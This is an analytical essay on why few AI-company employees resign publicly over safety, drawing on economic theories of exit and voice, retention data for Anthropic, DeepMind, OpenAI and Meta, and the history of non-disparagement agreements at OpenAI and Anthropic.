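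A bid for an online data-entry gig shows what someone will accept on joining, but not whether that person would stay through years of growing doubt, and 30 cents is weak evidence about choices that involve millions of dollars. The effect may still run in the same direction at AI companies. An employee who would have worked at Anthropic for less is harder for a rival to hire away, which would lower the leaving rate. But that mostly prevents departures to competitors, and it would prevent resignations over safety only while the employee still believed in the company's reputation.

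### Leaving or complaining

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. Hirschman argued that they can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organisation by complaining, which he called voice. Exit is attractive when something better is available, and otherwise people are left with voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

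Loyalty, in his account, is an attachment that makes people stay longer than they otherwise would, in the hope that they or someone else can put things right. This gives voice time to work. But managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, so voice is weakest when everyone knows that the complainers will stay whatever happens. *Listen Closely*, Adelman's essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, opens with the example of General James Mattis, who served for two years as President Trump's defence secretary despite profound disagreements with him before resigning.

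Hirschman's argument predicts that more people would leave OpenAI, while more at Anthropic would stay and raise objections internally, even if the two groups were equally worried. This is because people with doubts about OpenAI could move to Anthropic, but those with doubts about Anthropic had no equivalent place to go. The argument also predicts that more people will leave Anthropic when a better alternative appears, such as a well-funded organisation that examines AI companies from outside.

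Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, points out that exit can have an effect of its own because it signals dissatisfaction. The strength of the signal depends on who leaves, which is why Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean.

Hirschman also considered people who are still affected by an organisation after they leave it. Parents who move their child from a bad state school to a private one still live among people whom the state school educated. He thought their real choice was between voice from inside and voice from outside. An AI safety researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone is in the same position, because resigning makes them no safer. The main reasons to resign would be to oppose the company from outside or to stop contributing to the harm.

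If people who leave over safety mostly want to reduce the danger, we would expect a large share of them to speak out. For muting to explain the silence of a large group, there would have to be a strong cause, such as money, contracts, or a belief that criticism would help a worse company.

The same reasoning can keep people in their jobs. Someone who believes the organisation would behave even worse without them may stay longer as it deteriorates. Hirschman saw this in American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their superiors gave doubters a recognised role as the in-house dissenter, which eased everyone's conscience but made the objections predictable and easy to discount. So a lot of internal dissent doesn't show that management is listening. The "terrified" colleagues whom Benton describes at Anthropic are in a similar position to these officials.

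In a later essay on the book, Hirschman wrote that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice, except from the loyal, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI companies. Exit is expensive for someone with valuable unvested shares. Voice can also be a benefit, as the essay discusses. A researcher who warns the public may gain an audience, a clear conscience and a job with a safety organisation.

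### Keeping doubts private

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who, unlike Hirschman's complainers, do not say what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's beliefs in public because of social pressure. In his account, a person weighs the discomfort of hiding an opinion against the disapproval they would face for voicing it. That disapproval weakens as more people dissent, so each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must already be dissenting before they will join in.

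Kuran's 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe illustrates this with ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person at 0% dissents alone, because 10% of the group is not enough for anyone else to join. Suppose one of the two people at 20% becomes slightly bolder and will dissent at 10%. That person joins, which raises the share to 20% and brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are dissenting. A small change in one person's attitude has almost completely reversed the opinion the group expresses in public.

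If this describes AI companies, the share of leavers who spoke out before 2026 was a poor measure of how many were worried. Internal dissent would also have been low, or confined to close friends, because the pressure comes from colleagues. The replies from Anthropic's staff after Coxon's thread could have been the start of such a cascade. Coxon's complaint about what senior researchers said in public and in private describes much the same behaviour, although he was accusing particular people rather than testing a theory.

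Kuran's theory is hard to disprove after the event, because people who hid their doubts for years and people who formed new doubts last month may start to speak in the same week. Kuran also noted that once opinion has turned, those who had supported the old order have a reason to claim that they never did. Evidence from before the turn, such as the two internal documents Sharma wrote before he left Anthropic, is therefore more useful. Vendrov's memoir and Zarkesh's letter deserve slightly less weight as evidence of old doubts, because both appeared after Coxon had made such doubts respectable. The effect also seems likely to be weaker among AI researchers, who mostly risk friendships, references and future jobs, than among dissidents in Eastern Europe, who risked prison.

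Besides social pressure, a loyal employee might keep quiet to benefit the company. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) predicted that employees who identify with their employer, feeling its successes and failures as their own, would be readier to do unethical things for its benefit, especially if they believe strongly in returning favours. In two field studies, people who identified strongly and also believed in returning favours were more likely to do such things, which included concealing damaging information from the public.

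A mission does not protect against this. Bingham told BYU News that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, was a "high-mission, strong-values organization". *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of research on the harms of identifying strongly with an organisation, describes people who come to rely on belonging to it for almost all their needs and who may suppress their disagreement.

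These findings are correlations, and working at an AI company or leaving it quietly is not misconduct. But they suggest how fit with the mission could reduce exits, internal dissent and the share of leavers who speak out. Zarkesh's account of how uncomfortable it was to question his own work is an example. A company where everyone has examined the mission and agrees with it would also have few exits and little dissent. It would differ from one where people avoid questioning the mission mainly in what they said after leaving, when they had less reason to feel loyal.

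### Shares and silence

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. Options give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so they are worth more when the share price rises. An employee who holds options in a company that is falsifying its accounts gains for as long as nobody finds out.

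AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016) describes a study of 784 class actions from 1996 to 2011 that accused 663 firms of misreporting. The study compared these firms with others that faced no such allegation. Posner (2016), a legal commentator, reports that the accused firms granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of all shares while the misreporting lasted, compared with 1.62% at the other firms. Among the accused firms, those with no known whistleblower had granted 2.44%, which is 78% more than the 1.37% granted by those with one.

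That is a large difference, but it does not show that the options caused the silence. Firms that were generous with options may have differed in other ways, such as growing faster or having more optimistic staff. The study describes its evidence as circumstantial, because it has no direct evidence of why employees did or did not report. Sloan, in a published discussion of the paper, goes further and calls it "puzzling in several respects".

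Owning shares could also have the opposite effect. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the case for silence alongside the argument that long-term shareholders have a reason to stop a problem before it destroys the company. A researcher with a large stake in Anthropic should want it to avoid a disaster, even if public criticism is a costly way to prevent one.

Fraud cases probably overstate how much the fear of a falling share price would silence an AI researcher. A fraud whistleblower exposes something illegal and the shares usually fall, whereas a researcher who says that AI may kill everyone reveals no crime and may not hurt the share price. Anthropic's trillion-dollar listing came two months after Coxon's thread. Shares more plausibly discourage researchers from leaving, since anyone who leaves before their shares vest forfeits them. Any effect on speech would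 be stronger if the company could take back or restrict the shares of former employees who criticised it.

### Contracts and silence

The best evidence on muting comes from laws that limited what contracts could forbid. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in California, New Jersey and Illinois. Between January 2019 and January 2020, these states barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law was the broadest, covering all unlawful acts in the workplace and applying to contracts that people had already signed.

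The researchers used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former staff rate their employers anonymously. They compared industries where NDAs were common with industries where they were rare, before and after the laws, and subtracted the same comparison for states without a new law. This removes the effect of anything that changed equally across a state's industries, such as new training on harassment. Their 2022 working paper used about 3.65 million reviews and a survey of 33,000 workers. In the survey, the share of workers bound by an NDA ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

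The average rating fell by about 6% after the laws, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), which summarises the published version. Reviewers wrote more about their employers' faults but no more about their good points. In the working paper, one-star reviews rose by 16%, and people who left negative reviews became 23% less likely to hide their job title. The change in how many hid their job title suggests that people felt safer, since the laws didn't require reviewers to identify themselves.

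Some of the change came from publicity rather than from the contracts. News coverage of NDAs accounted for 20–30% of the effects on ratings and hidden job titles. Reviews had also become more negative for a while after the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before any of the three laws. As Kuran's theory would predict, people had started to speak while their contracts were unchanged. An AI researcher might likewise speak after a colleague does, without any new legal right.

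A legal right may also have little effect. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) points out that employees may not know about such laws, or may still expect to need a lawyer or face informal retaliation. A former employee of a wealthy AI company could reasonably fear a lawsuit even if the company would probably lose it.

Letting employees speak more freely might even reduce departures. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that working conditions improved and staff turnover fell after states limited NDAs. Employers may have fixed problems they could no longer hide, or applicants may have chosen jobs better because they knew more about them.

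Of these studies, the work on NDAs applies best to AI researchers, because it measures what people say about an employer before and after the rules change. However, the laws protected statements about unlawful conduct, whereas much of what safety researchers object to is legal. Anonymous reviewers also risk less than someone who resigns under their own name, so contracts might silence named critics more than the study suggests. But a 6% fall in ratings is modest, so it would be surprising if ordinary confidentiality terms alone had reduced many public safety resignations to almost none.

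### Predictions for each explanation

These studies suggest what pattern each cause should produce, though none provides a number that could go straight into the four-term identity for Anthropic or DeepMind. Contract terms are the easiest cause to distinguish, because they should lower the share who speak without lowering total exits. Having no better employer to join should lower total exits without lowering the share who speak, and should increase internal dissent. Sincere agreement and social pressure both produce a calm workplace, so the grid below treats them separately even though both belong to the mission-fit explanation.

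The last column gives the sharpest tests, because some causes end on a known date, such as the day shares vest or the day a company releases people from a contract. But several causes weakened at nearly the same time in 2026. Coxon's thread in September made criticism more acceptable, and Anthropic's listing in November changed what its shares were worth and how easily holders could expect to sell them. A burst of criticism after both events would therefore fit more than one row of the table.

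| Explanation | Total exits | Share of safety leavers who speak | Internal dissent | When the cause weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the mission: sincere agreement | Low | About normal | Low | If the company's goals change, early recruits leave and explain why |
| Fit with the mission: social pressure to agree | Low | Low | Low in the open, higher among friends | Many people voice old doubts within a short time |
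| Company shares | Low until shares vest | Low while leavers hold shares, if criticism could cost them money | Little change | Exits rise after vesting, and criticism rises after people sell |
| Arrivals from OpenAI, with no better employer to join next | Low | About normal | High | Exits rise when a better employer appears |
| Contract terms | No change | Low, or vague statements | No change, or higher | Earlier leavers speak, and exits do not rise |
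| Dissent kept inside | Low, or delayed | About normal, with detailed grievances | High | If management stops listening, exits rise |

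## Workforce data on retention and moves between companies

Every explanation in the grid except contract terms predicts that relatively few people leave Anthropic and DeepMind. Outsiders can check this roughly, because most technology workers list their jobs on public websites. Two firms have used these listings to compare AI companies. Their figures help estimate the yearly leaving rate, one of the four terms in the identity, but don't show why people left or what they said afterwards.

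### SignalFire's retention study

The better-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It measured the share of each company's hires who were still there at the end of their second year. Anthropic kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

SignalFire took these figures from public LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own job histories and sometimes get the dates wrong or forget to update them. It counted all employees, including recruiters and sales staff. It left out companies too young to compare, such as xAI, and counted Meta as a whole because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. A profile shows when a job ended but not whether the employee resigned or was dismissed. Meta cut thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, so its 64% is a poor measure of how many people chose to leave.

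DeepMind's figure may be slightly too high for a different reason. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), DeepMind bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave and pays their normal salary in the meantime. These researchers might well keep listing DeepMind as their employer during that period.

Press accounts differ on which employees the 80% figure covers. Nolan wrote that it covers employees "hired over the last two years", but most of those people could not yet have completed a second year. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, gives the hiring period as 2021 to early 2023. That fits SignalFire's description of people hired at least two years earlier.

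These dates affect the comparison. Anthropic began in 2021, so its figure covers its first employees, possibly including the founders, while the OpenAI and DeepMind figures cover people who joined established organisations. The period also includes the leadership crisis at OpenAI, which may have caused some of the public resignations. Anyone OpenAI hired after November 2021 was still in their first two years when its board dismissed Sam Altman, and many were still there during the departures of 2024.

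The Anthropic group was small, too. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 300 near the end of the year. If SignalFire's group contained 150 people, Anthropic would have lost 30 of them within two years. It would have lost 33 at DeepMind's rate and about 50 at OpenAI's. The three-person gap with DeepMind could easily be luck, but the gap of about 20 with OpenAI probably isn't.

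Anthropic and DeepMind retained staff about equally well, and both did better than OpenAI. If a reputation for safety were the main reason people stayed, Anthropic should have been clearly ahead of DeepMind, because its reputation was stronger and many people joined DeepMind for its science. But the two companies could have reached similar figures for different reasons. Belief in the mission may have kept people at Anthropic, while good pay, interesting research and restrictions on joining rivals may have kept them at DeepMind.

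SignalFire favoured the first kind of reason, at least for Anthropic. Two months after the report, it published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), for which it "partnered" with Nick Lewis, who ran recruiting for Anthropic's sales and marketing jobs. The article says that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. LinkedIn profiles can't show why people stay, and a company's recruiter has an interest in giving this reason. The article also reports that candidates accepted 88% of Anthropic's job offers for technical roles and 95% for sales and marketing.

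The article is evidence of a working relationship between the two firms, but it doesn't show that the relationship existed when SignalFire compiled the retention figures, or that it affected them. Anyone with the same profiles could repeat the calculation, so the relationship is a better reason to doubt SignalFire's explanation of the figures than the figures themselves.

### How many public resignations should retention prevent?

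A two-year figure is easier to use after converting it to a yearly one. If the same proportion of people leave each year, then:

yearly leaving rate = 1 − √(two-year retention)

If the same share of employees leaves each year, Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80% means that about 10.6% leave annually, since the square root of 0.80 is about 0.894. The same calculation for OpenAI, where two-year retention is 67%, gives about 18.1%. The annual rates for DeepMind and Meta are 11.7% and 20%.

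OpenAI's leaving rate was therefore about 1.7 times Anthropic's. If the two companies had been the same size, with the same share of leavers going over safety and the same share of those speaking publicly, OpenAI would have had about 1.7 times as many public safety resignations. Retention alone can't explain a larger gap. Anthropic's rate of 10.6% isn't remarkably low, either. SignalFire (2026), the next edition of the report, has no new two-year figures for the AI companies, but it puts yearly attrition among engineers at a dozen large technology companies at about 9%. That benchmark is imperfect, since it covers only engineers and includes long-serving ones, who tend to leave less often than recent hires.

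The expected number of public safety resignations is also very small. At Anthropic's leaving rate, a company with 2,500 staff would lose about 265 people a year. Suppose 5% of them leave over safety and 10% of those say so publicly. Both percentages are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured either one. About 13 people would then leave over safety, and the expected number who say so publicly would be 1.3. At OpenAI's leaving rate, the same company would lose 453 people, about 23 of them over safety, with an expected 2.3 saying so publicly.

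If people decide independently, the number of public safety resignations each year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The company with Anthropic's leaving rate would then have none in about 27% of years, and the one with OpenAI's rate would have none in about 10%. In roughly 41% of years, the company with the lower leaving rate would have at least as many as the other. A year or two of news coverage could easily give the wrong impression of which company was losing more people over safety.

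Different invented percentages would change the expected numbers but not their ratio. If 10% left over safety and 20% of those spoke, the expected numbers would be about 5.3 and 9.1, and the second would still be 1.7 times the first. To explain a five-to-one difference, for example, between companies of equal size, the share who leave over safety or the share who speak would have to differ by a factor of about three.

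In practice, the companies were not the same size, and Anthropic grew very quickly. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it grew at a steady percentage rate between those dates, it had about 2,500 employees at the end of 2025, the number used in the example above.

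Person-years worked are a rough measure of how many opportunities staff had to resign. Under the same assumption of steady growth, Anthropic's staff worked about 2,200 person-years in 2024 and 2025 combined, and about 2,800 in the first nine months of 2026. Because of headcount growth alone, more than half of the opportunities since the start of 2024 came in those nine months.

Growth is probably only part of the explanation. Sharma, Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon all left Anthropic during those nine months. About 56% of the person-years since the start of 2024 fell in 2026, so if each departure had been equally likely to fall in any person-year, the chance of all four falling in 2026 would be 0.56 to the fourth power, or about 10%. That is low enough to suggest that something else changed too, but four cases are too few to be sure, particularly as two of the four might have stayed silent if Coxon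 had not spoken. Unknown quiet exits in 2024 or 2025 would also change the calculation.

Growth also makes the 80% figure a weaker guide to retention at the company today. Anthropic had fewer than 940 people in September 2024, so fewer than one in five of its staff in September 2026 could have been there for two years. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at the company for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). His estimate is plausible because, at the growth rate implied by the filing, the workforce had doubled in a little over eight months. The people whose retention the 80% figure measured are now a small minority of Anthropic's staff, and Schneider's theory gives no reason to expect those hired during the rapid growth to behave as the first recruits did.

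### Moves between rivals

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

These ratios don't show how many people moved. A balance of 11 to 1 could mean that 11 engineers left DeepMind for Anthropic and one moved the other way, or that 110 left and ten moved the other way. DeepMind kept 78% of its recruits despite its lopsided balance with Anthropic.

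SignalFire's ratio may also partly reflect company size. Its wording about DeepMind suggests that the ratio counts people, and a larger company will tend to send more people to a smaller one because it has more to send. DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025, over six times as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2024. Adjusting an 11 to 1 count for that difference leaves a DeepMind employee only about 1.7 times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move to DeepMind. This correction is crude because it uses all staff, not just engineers, and it would be wrong if SignalFire had already adjusted for size. SignalFire itself thought some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team.

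Still, the overall movement was clearly toward Anthropic. During these years, engineers who disliked working at OpenAI or DeepMind could often get a job there. Some of those who moved were presumably worried about safety, and changing jobs let them act on that worry without announcing it. Anthropic's own engineers rarely moved the other way, whether because they were content or because they thought the alternatives were worse.

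### Zeki's arrivals and departures

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer study by the British data company Zeki, which analyzed 20,900 people at ten companies using public information it compiled in August 2026. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers and similar specialists, and left out managers, executives, interns and people in non-technical or customer-facing jobs. Its sample is therefore closer than SignalFire's to the people whose resignations are at issue, though it may have missed some who have little public presence.

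Zeki reports how many people a company hires for each one who leaves. At DeepMind, this ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 to 1 by the summer of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta.

It is tempting to read 22 to 1 as a sign of extraordinary loyalty. But a company that is growing quickly will have a high ratio whatever its staff think of it. It has to replace everyone who leaves and then hire more people to grow, so:

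arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + (growth rate ÷ leaving rate)

Both rates here are percentages of the headcount at the start of the year. A company of 1,000 people that loses 100 in a year must hire 200 to grow by 10%, which is a ratio of hires to departures of 2 to 1. If it loses the same number but doubles in size, it must hire 1,100, and the ratio is 11 to 1.

Nolan puts average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If all three had lost 10% of their staff each year, those growth rates alone would have produced ratios of about 16, 11 and 4 hires per departure. Anthropic would therefore have most of its high ratio even if its staff were no more likely to stay than staff at the other two companies.

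Dividing each company's growth rate by its ratio minus one gives a rough leaving rate of about 7% a year for Anthropic (152 ÷ 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (97 ÷ 4.7). Anthropic's rate is still lower after accounting for growth, and the gap is nearly three to one, compared with 1.7 to one in SignalFire's study. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone, but the gap could be wider among technical staff than among all staff.

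| Company | Two-year retention, all staff hired 2021 to early 2023 | Implied yearly leaving rate | Technical staff hired per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% | 22 (2025) |
| DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% | About 12 (spring 2023), about 2 (summer 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% | 3 (2025) |

The two measures can give very different results, as they did for Meta. It had the worst retention of the four in SignalFire's May 2025 report. That August, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) used newer SignalFire data to call Meta "Best in Show", because two engineers had joined it over the past year for each one who left. Semafor set Anthropic and OpenAI aside, saying their small headcounts and short histories made their retention difficult to assess.

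### What public profiles leave out

Neither study separates safety researchers from other staff, whose leaving rates could be very different. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 within months in 2024. At the 18.1% annual leaving rate derived from SignalFire's figures, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. His estimate is rough, but it suggests that a company's safety team can shrink rapidly while its overall retention looks ordinary. The same could have been true at Anthropic or DeepMind. Annual counts of the safety researchers who left those two companies would be better evidence than both studies combined.

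Company-wide retention rates have probably become less informative about safety researchers as the companies have taken on more ordinary business functions. About one in six employees at six leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, now works in human resources, finance or law, according to SignalFire's 2026 report. Those employees can resign over safety, but few have done so publicly, and whether they stay or leave affects the retention rate as much as a safety researcher's decision does.

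Zeki sorted DeepMind's technical staff by expertise, but the fields that Nolan reports are technical ones such as language models, computer vision and robotics. Specialists in language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of those who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan describes as a net loss. But if two people joined for every one who left, about 31 of these specialists arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind would then have gained specialists even as they became a smaller share of its staff.

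Workforce data don't record why people leave. A researcher who moved to Anthropic because DeepMind frightened him would have the same LinkedIn entry as one who wanted shares before the company went public. So would someone who resigned over safety and said nothing. The data can suggest that few people left, but they can't show whether those who did leave kept quiet about their reasons.

### DeepMind's losses in 2026

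DeepMind offers the best chance to see what happens to public safety resignations when many more people leave, but here too the ratio of arrivals to departures is weaker evidence than it looks. If 5% of DeepMind's technical staff had left every year, a slowdown in growth from 55% to 5% would by itself have cut the ratio from 12 to 1 down to 2 to 1. The starting ratio may also be too high, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain that quarter, in April 2023, and Zeki may have counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals.

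Other evidence shows fairly clearly that departures did rise. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini project, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers followed him. The AlphaFold2 paper names 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left, according to Nolan. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years to found a company now worth $5.1 billion. Jeff Dean left in August.

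Five current and former employees told Nolan that people had recently left because of cash-heavy offers from rivals such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. Some researchers also disliked how their work had changed. A former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 the *Financial Times* had reported that DeepMind was making it harder to publish, with a six-month delay for some strategically sensitive papers.

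Employees gave a similar account in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, which three engineers blamed on a failure to prioritize coding. One had long worked 60-hour weeks and said that people were burning out. Staff in London also feared that power was moving to California, which Google disputed. Google said that people often moved between technology companies. It had offered large bonuses and extra shares to keep some employees.

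These complaints are commercial and professional. Several are close to the opposite of a safety objection, because a researcher who resents being behind in the race, or who leaves because the next model is late, is not asking the company to slow down. Turner's resignation over the Pentagon contract is the only named departure in the same article for which Nolan gives an ethical reason.

Other AI companies lost people the same way DeepMind did. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers moving rapidly among all the leading companies. Some wanted more computing power or more say over what they built, and some feared AI would soon do their jobs and wanted to earn as much as possible first. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, had lost four co-founders within a year.

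By a rough calculation, people who publicly objected over safety made up a small share of departures from DeepMind. If only 5% of its roughly 6,000 employees left in a year, well below the 11.7% implied by SignalFire's figures, about 300 people would have left. Turner, Liguori, Chughtai and Engels would be little more than 1% of them. Including the unnamed DeepMind workers who the BBC reported were resigning over military contracts would raise the share, but probably not by much.

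When DeepMind's retention weakened, most of those who left seem to have had reasons other than safety. This suggests that its higher retention in earlier years mainly reflected fewer people leaving for money, a start-up or more freedom, so it probably explains little of the earlier lack of public safety resignations.

The weakness in this argument is that it depends on the reported reasons being more or less accurate, and they come from a handful of anonymous employees who may not know what their former colleagues were thinking. By Zeki's count, a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, where a DeepMind researcher worried about safety might well go, and some of them may have moved for that reason. But a source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new recruits who were coming for the money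 and not the mission.

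## Contract terms and whistleblower law

The contracts themselves are better evidence of whether contract terms explain why there have been few public resignations. Workforce data can't test this, because people update their LinkedIn profiles in the same way whether or not they have promised never to criticise a company.

### How a leaver comes to sign

Two kinds of contract terms restrict what former employees can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal what they learned at work, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and based entirely on public information. Someone who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can still call their former employer reckless, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

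Confidentiality agreements are standard at many technology companies, and employees usually sign them on joining. Non-disparagement clauses more often appear in severance agreements, in which a company offers money to someone it is dismissing or laying off in return for giving up legal claims and accepting other conditions. In *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, the lawyer Christine Shen (2024) says non-disparagement clauses have been standard in separation agreements for years, and argues that employers use them to shield badly behaved staff. The argument for the clauses is that a company often can't answer a former employee's account in public without exposing private facts about colleagues or inviting a lawsuit, so it pays the employee not to criticize it.

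A company can also put the clause in an employment contract, which binds people from their first day, or in general exit papers that it gives to everyone who leaves. The choice of document matters because a company that offers severance only to people it dismisses has nothing to offer someone who resigns, and may never ask them to sign. Someone who turns down severance gives up a new payment, whereas someone who refuses to sign exit papers could lose something they have already earned.

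### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, days after Leike and Sutskever resigned, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI used exit agreements of that kind. The terms forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Willison (2024) quotes her finding that people who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

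In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account of one man who declined and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his shares and instead said it could prevent him from selling them. This was also a serious threat, because OpenAI was private and its shareholders could sell only when it arranged a sale.

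Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed leaked documents containing such provisions. Altman may not have read them closely, but OpenAI's leaders had at least approved them.

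On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement clause. It also dropped the clause from its exit papers and released those who had signed it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the former employee.

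Piper later wrote that the mutual agreements included Sutskever's and probably those of the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. If so, Sutskever's warm farewell message is weaker evidence of what he believed, because he may already have agreed not to criticise OpenAI. Anthropic's founders may also have been legally bound not to criticise the company, which they left partly over safety.

It is harder to establish how many people the agreements silenced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from mid-2024, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed since 2017, although only later leavers had shares to lose. It asked former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence better evidence that they were not free. Few did. One person explained that OpenAI had released him from his promise not to criticise it but not from his promise to keep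 the agreement secret, so he had not felt able to announce his release until he wrote to OpenAI for permission.

Two signers described how the clause affected them and people they knew. Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions, and that it probably hadn't occurred to her that OpenAI could take back shares. She wanted a reputation for keeping promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information, but she had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that the clause's main effect was on how constrained people felt, because suing a critic would have looked so bad for OpenAI. He wrote that some may have felt very constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause.

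Barnes still thought that she and many others had held back criticism of AI companies, except among a few people they trusted. She blamed three other things more:

- Confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company.
- Companies have informal power over critics, from losing interest in a research collaboration to making life harder for the critic's friends on the staff.
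- Many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

None of these ended when OpenAI withdrew its exit papers. Barnes is only one witness, and she had already sold her shares, so someone whose savings were still in OpenAI might have put the money first.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had done something similar. Citing private information, he said the company had offered at least one employee a large financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it or reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested shares, but thought the effect on public debate was about as bad.

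Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested shares, but had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing these terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's reversal, because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to disclose that, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

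McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka said this looked like a lie to him, because the agreements he knew about clearly required signers to keep the clause secret. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was claiming only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed a confidential non-disparagement agreement, not that it had never offered one.

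Habryka was right about the secrecy, at least in the one case whose wording is public. Neel Nanda, a researcher who later joined DeepMind, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and received a cash payment for signing a separation agreement. The agreement clearly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Nanda published its main terms after Anthropic released him from that obligation. He thought McCandlish might not have known about the agreement. He also doubted that he was the employee Habryka had in mind, so there were probably at least two such agreements.

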